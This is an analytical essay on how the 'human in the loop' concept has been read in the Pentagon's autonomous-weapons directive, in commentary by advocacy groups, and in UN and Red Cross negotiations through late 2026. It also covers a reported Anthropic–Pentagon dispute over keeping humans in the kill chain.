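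The phrase "human in the loop" also sets no minimum for what the person has to contribute. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is as much in the loop as someone who studies the target for an hour. DiNapoli quotes a former C-RAM operator, who said the human "just presses the button" that authorises the gun to track and destroy the incoming round.

His third objection to the loop is that it draws attention to the operator and away from the designers. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew in its first report. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. In the mode the ship was using, another station could take over the steering, and the crew became confused about which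 station had it. The steering system was not autonomous, and many people were in the loop.

DiNapoli's last objection to the phrase is that using it means starting with the machine and then finding a place for the person, although people are responsible for war. This objection is more a matter of emphasis than the other three, and a planner could accept it without changing any weapon.

The McCain collision supports the directive's approach better than it supports DiNapoli's alternative. The Pentagon already applies its standard of judgment to weapon design and requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. DiNapoli wants the department to adopt "meaningful human control" for choosing and attacking targets. He thinks the department already applies such a standard in practice, though in scattered rules.

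Horowitz agrees with DiNapoli that the loop should be abandoned but disagrees about what should replace it. Their disagreement is smaller than their two phrases suggest, because DiNapoli would let people establish control at several stages, including the weapon's development. A missile that nobody can recall after launch might therefore meet DiNapoli's standard, which would remove much of Horowitz's objection. Campaigners would be harder to satisfy. By 2016 Human Rights Watch had asked for meaningful control over individual attacks, and Horowitz's uncrewed jets might not provide it, because they would choose each bomber to attack themselves after a commander had approved the mission.

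## Does the directive require a human in the loop?

The directive does not require a human in the loop. It requires designers to allow for appropriate human judgment, and it lets some weapons fire without a human command. Many people, including senior officers, have thought otherwise, although the drafters left out the word "loop".

Readers disagreed from the start about whether the directive requires a human in the loop. Within two weeks of its release, Mark Gubrud and Noel Sharkey wrote that it cleared the way for autonomous weapons, although Gubrud added several qualifications. Human Rights Watch concluded in April 2013 that the directive required a human in the loop for lethal force. In 2022 Gregory Allen of CSIS argued that it neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, but did require senior officials to review some of these weapons.

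### A moratorium with waivers

Human Rights Watch welcomed what it called the directive's "basic requirement" that a human be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. It described the policy as "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers. In its press release, it called the policy the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons and said the requirement applied "for now".

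Under paragraph 4.c.(3), autonomous weapons "may be used" to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Human Rights Watch took this to mean that the Pentagon could not use them for anything else, so it treated the senior approval in paragraph 4.d as a waiver of a ban. The wording of 4.d partly supports this reading, because the paragraph covers weapons that fall "outside the policies" in 4.c, which sounds like an exception to a rule.

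Paragraph 4.c lists the weapons that officials will consider under ordinary procedures, and 4.d names the people who must approve the rest, so 4.c does not ban weapons outside its list. The directive uses the word "waiver" only for skipping the senior review's checks in an emergency. The Department of Defense made this structure clearer in the 2023 text. Senior approval is now the general rule for autonomous weapons, and the old 4.c list has become a list of exemptions that no longer contains the phrase "may be used".

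Paragraph 4.c.(2) also conflicts with the claim that the directive requires a human in the loop. It lets a supervised gun select an incoming missile and fire without a command. Under Human Rights Watch's own definitions, the human is then on the loop rather than in it. Human Rights Watch could answer that destroying a missile is not lethal force, or that such guns are automatic rather than autonomous.

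Those answers do not help with paragraph 4.a, which contains the standard of human judgment. That standard only makes sense if at least some weapons without a human in the loop can meet it. Paragraph 4.a applies to autonomous weapons by name, and the senior officials have to check that each weapon they review meets the standard. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets without further human intervention, so if "appropriate" judgment always meant that a person picks each target, every autonomous weapon would fail the review.

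"Moratorium" is easier to defend as a description of practice. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had needed the senior review, and Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to pass it. If nobody applies for approval, outsiders can't easily distinguish an approval requirement from a moratorium. Tan wrote in July 2026 that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive fully autonomous weapon. He added that the Pentagon has never directly said that it isn't deploying them.

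The policy differs from a moratorium, which a government normally has to lift before anyone can go ahead. If someone applied for approval of a lethal autonomous weapon, the three officials could grant it without changing the policy.

The restrictions also start later in development than the word "moratorium" suggests. Michael Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive did not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. That work consists of laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. Engineers can therefore build and test an aircraft that picks its own targets before the three officials have to consider it.

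Human Rights Watch called the directive "a policy of voluntary self-restraint" in 2013, but later described it quite differently. In 2023 Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the reissued version was "not a policy of self-restraint". Human Rights Watch wrote in its own review of the reissue that the directive did not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon and allowed people to develop, produce and use them if officials approved.

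The rules had changed too little to explain this, and Human Rights Watch itself wrote that the new text did not radically change the old one. The political situation had changed more. In 2013 no other country had published a policy, and campaigners hoped the United States would turn its temporary restrictions into a permanent ban, so they had a reason to emphasise how close the directive already came to one. By 2023 more than 70 countries wanted a treaty, and the same approval procedure looked weak compared with what they were asking for.

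### A green light

Gubrud thought the directive looked at first like "a stony rejection" of a ban. As evidence that the United States would go ahead with autonomous weapons, he quoted an instruction that commanders "shall" use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in accordance with the directive. He left out the rest of the instruction, which requires commanders to use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, operator training and approval. The instruction governs how commanders use the weapons they have, without ordering them to use any.

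On closer examination, Gubrud found "a more complicated picture". He wrote that the policy "basically green-lights" semi-autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, against any kind of target. Paragraph 4.c.(1) supports this reading, since such weapons go through ordinary approval whatever their target. He also recognised that the exemptions for autonomous weapons were narrow, and said only that lethal ones aimed at people were "not ruled out".

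His prediction about how the senior review would work is less well supported. He thought that approving one of these weapons "would not be extraordinary" because the directive has a separate set of guidelines for them. But organisations also write procedures for things they expect to do rarely, and there is no public record of an approval under the 2012 text.

Another of his predictions has held up better. He expected the Pentagon to deny that it had approved such programmes and to point to the policy when people asked about killer robots. The Pentagon made that denial in 2019, but by 2023 officials would not say even that much. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and that the policy would let it field autonomous weapons "safely,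 responsibly, and in accordance with the law" if it needed them.

Sharkey (2012) was blunter in *America’s mindless killer robots must be stopped*, a newspaper column of 3 December arguing for a ban on robots that select and kill targets independently. Introducing the column in ICRAC's *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, he wrote that the directive "gave clearance for the development of autonomous weapons".

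The word "clearance" is accurate for the weapons that paragraph 4.c exempts, such as a radar jammer or a supervised gun on a crewed ship, although even those need ordinary approval. It is misleading for a drone that hunts people, because paragraph 4.d only names the officials whose permission the developers need. The directive may even have made such a drone harder to develop, since the Pentagon had no public policy on autonomy in weapons before November 2012 and the requirement for senior officials' signatures was probably new.

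Sharkey had a better argument against the exemptions. Human Rights Watch cited his column when it warned that fights between robots are inherently unpredictable and could cause unforeseen harm to civilians. The directive treats weapons that attack equipment more leniently, which makes sense only if a mistake in targeting equipment is unlikely to kill anyone.

A published route to approval can also encourage people to use it. The 2023 reissue was 24 pages long, up from 15, yet experts told Breaking Defense that it made approval easier. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it would "give a green light to commanders and project managers", because they now knew which criteria they had to satisfy. Paul Scharre said that the older version had required a review without explaining how to start one.

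Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, used an example to show how much one of the new exemptions might allow. A robot dog carrying supplies wanders near enemy tanks. Because the exemption covers the defence of unmanned vehicles, the dog could carry an autonomous cannon without senior approval, provided that an operator supervised the cannon and it did not target people. Kallenborn pointed out that tanks usually have people inside, and that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defensive.

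The green-light interpretation is therefore more accurate for defensive weapons than for offensive ones, and for the 2023 text than for the 2012 text. Neither version gives advance permission for a weapon that searches for and kills people.

### Review without a ban

Allen's interpretation for CSIS is closest to the text. Paragraphs 4.a, 4.c and 4.d do not mention a human in the loop or rule out any type of weapon. Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, agreed in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

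Allen counted eleven requirements in the senior review, and the Department of Defense text lists the same number, five before development and six before fielding. He called the process "incredibly rigorous" and thought the strongest proof was perhaps that nobody had attempted it. That inference is doubtful, because the armed services may not yet have wanted a weapon that needed the review. Nobody can tell how rigorous the review is until it has been used, and in an urgent case the deputy secretary could waive every requirement except the two legal reviews.

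Allen wrote partly to correct people inside the military. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled capabilities and requirements for the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" and that existing policy required a human somewhere in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong".

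Pelini was wrong about authorising each engagement. A swarm of drones approaching a base full of soldiers is the kind of attack paragraph 4.c.(2) describes, so his office would not have needed the senior officials' approval to propose a supervised gun that fires by itself. But his remark about authority was partly right. If "out of the loop" means nobody can stop the weapon, the exemption does not apply, and a lethal version would have needed their approval.

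An office that wrongly believes the policy forbids automatic fire may never ask for a defence it is allowed to build. It may end up with one that has to wait for a person before firing, even when twenty drones arrive at once. Allen found it remarkable that a colonel responsible for counter-drone technology could misunderstand the policy this way nearly a decade after its release.

General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, was more careful in April 2021. He said a human had to be in the decision-making process for "a lethal effect against another human". He presented this as his own limit and said he thought it was "well within our current policies". Murray may not have misread the policy, since a commander can set a stricter rule than it requires and still comply with it. But Breaking Defense reported the requirement as official policy, and Allen corrected that too.

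Murray's rule is also close to the directive's default. Under the 2012 text, a supervised weapon that selects people as targets falls outside the exemption, so nobody can field one through the ordinary process. But the directive lets the senior officials make an exception, which Murray's rule does not allow.

The two officers probably did not take the idea from Human Rights Watch. Singer had found military people promising a human in the loop before the directive existed, and they continued to do so afterwards. According to an essay in the magazine Providence, defence officials reassured audiences at many events that a human would always be in the loop because department policy required it, but this "is not now, nor has it ever been" the policy.

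### The promise about nuclear weapons

According to the essay, the only mention of a human in the loop in all the department's strategy and policy is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise about the use of nuclear weapons. That promise applies "in all cases" and names no officials who could approve an exception.

This is good evidence that the US government uses the phrase when it wants to make that commitment. The evidence is weaker for 2012 than for 2023, because the 2012 and 2022 documents are ten years apart and were probably written by different people. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, it had already made the nuclear promise, so its officials had the wording available and still kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" for other weapons.

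The contrast is limited because the nuclear sentence does not define the loop either, and it covers actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. A human might be in that loop just by checking a radar warning, without giving the order to fire. Paragraphs 4.a, 4.c and 4.d would settle the question about ordinary weapons even without the nuclear promise.

### Judgment, responsibility and the "kill chain" in 2026

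In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a stronger requirement than paragraph 4.a, which only requires that weapons be designed to allow people to exercise that judgment. The draft would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

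Senator Mark Kelly proposed a provision on human responsibility. Its purpose, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, was to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. A person can have that authority without approving every shot, for example by deciding where a weapon may operate and answering for what it does there.

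The committee's technical requirements come closer to putting a human on the loop. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. The directive requires this only of weapons in its supervised class. If Congress passed these requirements without exceptions, a missile that chooses its own target and nobody can recall might be illegal, even if the senior officials would approve it.

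The senators were not trying to keep autonomous weapons out of service, since the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only categorical ban is on letting an AI or autonomous system decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Nuclear Posture Review also sets an absolute rule for nuclear weapons.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order to update the directive, does not mention a loop. It requires military AI to respect the chain of command, which it defines as the succession of individuals who exercise authority and control. This makes commanders responsible for the weapons but leaves open whether an operator has to approve an attack.

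In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic proposed contractual safeguards that would have kept a human in the "kill chain", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026). This could require less than keeping a human "in the loop". The kill chain is the sequence of decisions that leads to a lethal strike, starting with finding the target, so an analyst who identified a truck would be in it even if software later decided to fire. To guarantee that a human orders the strike, the contract would have to specify which decision the person makes.

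Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic* that emails released by a court showed a fight over such guardrails, not over access to the company's AI. One correspondent was Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the 2023 directive, that under secretary is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development.

*Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) transcribes a podcast interview in which Michael gave his side. He wanted to use Anthropic's AI for "all lawful purposes". In one of his examples, a swarm of drones attacks a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI separates the real drones from decoys and aims a laser at the real ones. In another, a hypersonic missile leaves two minutes to respond. He said Anthropic's representatives told him to call them in such a case, though he acknowledged that the company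 denied this.

The directive already lets a supervised laser defend a crewed base without a command for each shot, so a contract that required a person to approve every shot would have been stricter than Pentagon policy. Michael also objected to any supplier setting limits, and said that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where it can fly a plane. He might therefore have rejected Anthropic's terms even if the directive had required a human in the loop and the terms had repeated it word for word.

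Some commentators wanted the update to add a firmer requirement. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the September deadline, argued in its headline for "hardcoding human control" instead of relying on definitions. Requiring a human in the loop would contradict the exemption for supervised guns, so officials would have to remove that exemption, which would leave ships and bases with slower defences, or state that the rule does not apply to them.

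## How the United Nations and the Red Cross took up the loop terms

Officials at the United Nations first used the loop terms to explain autonomous weapons to diplomats. The diplomats then spent more than a decade negotiating over these weapons, and the draft they were working on at the end of 2025 does not mention a loop. It includes some wording from the Pentagon, the Red Cross and the campaigners.

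### Heyns's definitions and the "wider loop"

Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought all three terms to the Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). He used the term "lethal autonomous robotics" for robotic weapons that, after activation, need no further human intervention to choose a target and attack it. His definition is almost exactly the Pentagon's, and he wrote that Human Rights Watch endorsed it too.

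He then described autonomy as a continuum from armed drones, which have a human in the loop, to lethal autonomous robots, with humans out of the loop. He used "on the loop" for supervised robots, as Human Rights Watch had.

The definition and the explanation are not quite consistent. A gun that selects and fires at its own targets while an operator has plenty of time to stop it is a lethal autonomous robot under the definition, because it needs no further intervention, but under the explanation it is one only if the operator cannot really use the override. Heyns had treated the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch as agreeing on this point, but they differ, since the Pentagon counts every supervised weapon of this kind as autonomous.

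Heyns probably intended the narrower reading. He listed Phalanx and C-RAM among weapons already in use, and wrote in the same paragraph that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. His list also included the Harpy, which his predecessor, Philip Alston, had described as having a man in the loop. Heyns called it an autonomous "Fire-and-Forget" weapon but did not explain why it fell short of full lethal autonomy. Perhaps he thought a weapon aimed at radars was not lethal in the relevant sense.

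Human Rights Watch had said that supervision fails because operators have too little time or too many aircraft. Heyns added that the supervisor may not have access to the information behind the machine's decision. An operator could have a full minute to review a target, for example, but see only a red box around a truck and have no way to find out why the software had drawn it. Heyns considered such a person "de facto out of the loop".

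Heyns also wrote that people would at least stay in a "wider loop", because they would program the robot's goals and decide when to activate it. Schmitt and Thurnher made a similar observation that spring to argue that humans are never really out of the loop. Heyns did not think the wider loop was enough. He asked every country to declare a moratorium on these weapons and praised the Pentagon directive, which he and Human Rights Watch both read as a form of moratorium.

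Heyns used "out of the loop" rhetorically in his moral argument: "Taking humans out of the loop also risks taking humanity out of the loop." He argued that a person must make each decision to kill and take responsibility for the death, even if robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. This requirement would also protect enemy fighters.

It is less clear whether the law already requires such a person. Heyns told Army Technology that the law does not explicitly say a human should make the decision. This could mean that the law does not require a human in the loop, or that its drafters took one for granted, and Heyns did not claim to know which was right.

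He presented the report on 30 May 2013. According to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, he told the council that drones still had a "human in the loop" who decided to use lethal force. Common Dreams (2013) quotes him as also saying that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". This last phrase was close to one that campaigners had introduced the month before.

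### The move to the weapons convention

In November 2013, 117 states parties to the UN weapons convention agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. They called the subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The decision did not define these weapons or mention a loop. It also moved the main discussion from a human rights body to a disarmament forum that works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

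Human Rights Watch published *Shaking the Foundations* in time for the meeting. The report simplified the organization's own scheme by contrasting remotely controlled drones with fully autonomous weapons, which would have no human "in the loop". But on-the-loop weapons have no human in the loop either, and Human Rights Watch had left the well-supervised ones out of the ban it proposed in 2012. Elsewhere, the report used a better test, describing weapons that fire "without meaningful human intervention".

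The experts met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey debated whether robots could ever follow the laws of war. The French ambassador who chaired the meeting reported that many speakers thought "meaningful human control" could be a useful idea, while others wanted to study it further. A formal group of governmental experts took over the subject after a decision in 2016. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, which refer to human responsibility and "human-machine interaction" instead of a loop.

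Some governments did keep loop language. In 2015 two Dutch advisory councils used the phrase "wider loop", as Heyns had. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets matching preset characteristics and that nobody can stop after launch. They thought people could still exercise meaningful control over such a weapon by choosing those characteristics and deciding where to use it. The Dutch government accepted this view and presented it in Geneva in 2017.

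Heyns mentioned the wider loop in a report calling for a moratorium. The Netherlands later used the idea to explain how a weapon that people cannot stop could be acceptable. The Dutch argument, like Horowitz's account of human judgment, depends on how well planners can predict what the weapon will encounter.

### The Red Cross and "critical functions"

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began by distinguishing automated weapons from autonomous ones in a 2011 report on the challenges of modern war. This distinction did not concern the operator's role. An automated weapon, such as a sentry gun or certain anti-vehicle mines, can work independently once deployed. An autonomous weapon can learn or adapt to changing circumstances.

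By this test, a gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line counts as automated rather than autonomous, even if nobody is watching it. Few existing weapons would have counted as autonomous, although some already chose their own targets. The distinction was also hard to apply, because engineers do not agree on how much a machine must adapt before it stops being automatic. Human Rights Watch had the same difficulty when it called Phalanx automatic.

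The ICRC held its own meeting of experts in March 2014, two months before the diplomats met, and focused on what it called the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. It held a second meeting on these functions in March 2016. By then its working definition covered any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting could include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. A simple weapon could therefore count as autonomous, but an aircraft that flew itself did not if a person still selected and attacked the targets.

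The ICRC's definition is much closer to the Pentagon's directive than to the loop scheme. Both the ICRC and the Pentagon consider who selects the target, and both count a supervised gun as autonomous if it can fire without waiting for its operator. Like Human Rights Watch, the ICRC names the use of force as a separate function that a person might control, but it does not classify weapons by whether the operator can override them. It treats the ability to intervene as a question of how to regulate a weapon that already meets the definition.

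The change made it easier to discuss weapons already in service. Officials could examine how crews used Phalanx without first arguing about whether the gun was intelligent enough to be autonomous. The change also made the definition so broad that a ban on everything it covered would have included many missile defences. The ICRC proposed banning only the weapons that target people.

In comments on a 2024 draft, Article 36 (2024) quoted a description of what distinguishes these weapons from ordinary ones. They apply force according to a generalised "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. This identifies the problem more accurately than "out of the loop" does, because a commander who launches a Harpy has made a real decision but does not know which radar it will hit.

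### Why campaigners changed the question to control

Article 36, the British campaign group, introduced "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper about British policy. The British government had said its weapons would always be under human control. The group adopted the word "control" and asked what would make such control more than nominal. It wanted international law to require meaningful human control over every individual attack.

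The group later explained that it started from two ideas. The first was that almost everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second, which the loop categories do not account for, was that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any useful sense.

"Meaningful human control" also suited diplomats, because a government could support the principle before deciding which weapons to prohibit and without agreeing with Human Rights Watch about where "on the loop" ended. The phrase combined easily with the ICRC's definition. In 2018, for example, the European Parliament described lethal autonomous weapons as lacking meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets.

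The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate". In a November 2014 paper, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which studies weapons issues for member states, found the phrase intuitively appealing although nobody had defined it precisely. The vagueness helped to start the discussion, but it also let governments support the phrase while expecting very different rules. The United States still preferred "judgment".

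Campaigners have since become flexible about the wording. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delivered in January 2026, treated "meaningful human control" and the negotiators' "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as alternatives. The organisation cared more about a clear ban on weapons that lacked such control than about the choice of phrase.

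Loop terms remained useful for explaining the subject to other audiences. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), for example, has a section headed "Human in the loop". The commission is an independent public body, so the heading does not show what the Australian government wanted in a treaty.

### The Geneva text, 2024–2026

In 2023 the convention's members asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording let the group draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks.

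The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 does not contain the word "loop". It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A supervised gun fits both this description and the Pentagon's.

The chair had put the word "identify" back into this version, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Some participants feared that it would narrow the definition. If an autonomous weapon also had to identify its target by itself, a government could argue that the Harpy did not qualify, because the engineer who loaded a description of the enemy radar had already identified the target. The chair therefore added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.

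The negotiators changed the wording on the human's role several times:

| Date | Wording | How the text used it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | Counted weapons that need only nominal human input as operating without it |
| November 2024 | Context-appropriate human control and judgement | Prohibited weapons that operate without it |
| December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Described it as needed, and listed ways in which states "should" ensure it |
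| September 2026 | "Control and human judgment", as the chair described the final report | Required it to ensure compliance with the law |

The July 2024 draft included a sentence on nominal input that came close to Human Rights Watch's treatment of ineffective supervisors. Article 36 welcomed the sentence because it closed a loophole, but the December 2025 text omitted it. A government could now argue that a weapon is not autonomous because a person intervenes, even if that person approves every attack within a second and never looks at the target. The text's request that states reduce automation bias applies only to weapons that meet its definition of autonomous.

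The prohibition also weakened. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version included a ban on weapons without human control and judgement. In early 2025 Article 36 (2025) still praised the combination of a duty to keep control and a prohibition on weapons that lacked it. By January 2026 Human Rights Watch had complained that the text did not make clear that a lack of control was a reason for a ban.

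The December 2025 text does offer a list of practical measures. States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command. They should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission without a person. It should also be possible to deactivate it in time, "and/or" it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

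A commander who sends out a drone to hunt radars might therefore restrict it to one model of radar, a square ten kilometres wide, one hour and two attacks. An investigator could check each of those limits afterwards. This drone would have the same loop label as one that roamed a whole country for a week.

The measures do not require a human in the loop or on it. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can recall could comply if it destroys itself after an hour. The text also sets no limit on the area, the time or the number of attacks. A government that wanted a very large area could call it appropriate in the context, and critics object to the Pentagon's standard for the same reason.

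### Agreement in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries involved at nearly 130. When in den Bosch presented the report, he described its contents without mentioning a loop.

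Earlier on 4 September, the chair had stated for the record that the group understood its definition to depend on what a weapon can do, according to the automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A sentry gun with an automatic mode would therefore count even if its designers meant soldiers to approve every shot. Human Rights Watch's 2012 categories had left this unclear.

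The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning, ordering or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it only a class of targets and it selects which objects to attack. This explanation closely matches the Pentagon's 2023 definition of a "specific target group", which also gives a formation as an example. There is no record of who proposed the expression in Geneva, but Russia and China have accepted a text containing a distinction that the Pentagon uses to classify its own weapons.

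States agreed less about control. Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its understanding that the text does not require "constant direct human control" during every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could help armies follow the law. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

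The order of the words may matter. Both the chair and Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgment", in which "human" clearly applies to the judgment but not necessarily to the control. A government that wanted to count automatic limits on a weapon as "control" might find this difference useful, though it is tiny in ordinary use. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, one event held alongside the September session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

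The ICRC supported the July 2026 draft as a basis for a treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the definition and the requirement for human judgement and control, and praised a paragraph requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch had protested in January that negotiators had deleted similar wording, so the text had become stronger again on this point.

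But the ICRC wanted two further rules that the loop categories cannot express, because the rules concern the target and not the operator. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present or coming near. It also wanted other autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A bus that has carried soldiers may be a lawful target, then go back to carrying schoolchildren before the weapon strikes, while a warship is much less likely to change its use. Under these rules, Phalanx could shoot at missiles by itself, but no army could use a sentry gun that selects people, even with an attentive supervisor.

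### The review conference of November 2026

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch wrote that the September report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was sufficient for treaty negotiations. More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work, up from 42 a year earlier. By the middle of the convention's review conference in November, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

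The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Delegates agreed to continue the talks for two more years (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduces two contrasting descriptions of the result. A Swiss news report called it a minimal consensus and named the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons.

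Both descriptions can be accurate, because diplomats can draft an instrument without agreeing that it will bind anyone. But the result fell short of the UN Secretary-General's goal of a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In den Bosch had predicted this in March, according to ThePrint.

The General Assembly decides by vote, which offers a way around the consensus rule. Its resolutions do not use loop terms either. The first one on these weapons, in December 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect views on several subjects, including "the role of humans in the use of force". The second, resolution 79/62, passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York in 2025. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by in den Bosch, records that the chair of the Geneva group briefed the consultations. These resolutions cannot ban a weapon, but they show that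 support for action is much wider than the Geneva outcome suggests.

### Did the loop terms help or delay the talks?

The best argument for the loop terms is that they helped people who were not engineers understand the subject quickly. The Human Rights Council had spent years discussing drones, and when Heyns needed to explain why autonomous weapons were different, he could simply say that a drone still had a human in the loop. The idea still works for newspaper readers, even without the jargon. The Swiss report of November 2026 described the weapons as able to kill without a human giving the final order to fire, which is the test for whether a human is in the loop.

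Critics can argue that the terms made agreement look closer than it was. Nearly everyone could promise to keep a human in the loop because, as Horowitz complained, the promise had more than one meaning. While diplomats discussed whether a person was involved, they could put off deciding how much that person had to know, how large an area a weapon could search and for how long. The Geneva group's list of measures addresses those questions, thirteen years after Heyns's report.

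This criticism is fair about the content of the rules, but it does not explain most of the delay. The 2019 principles did not use loop terms, yet the group needed seven more years to agree on its report. In November 2026 the main dispute was whether to negotiate binding law. Better vocabulary would not have persuaded the United States, or Russia, which saw no need for new restrictions.

The phrases that replaced the loop terms are also open to more than one reading, which may have helped the group reach consensus. Türkiye could accept "control" because it put on record that the word did not mean constant direct control, while Austria could accept the same text as a step towards a treaty requiring humans to remain in control at all times. If the text had stated how many attacks a weapon may carry out before a person has to check it, at least one of the two countries would probably have refused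 to join the consensus.
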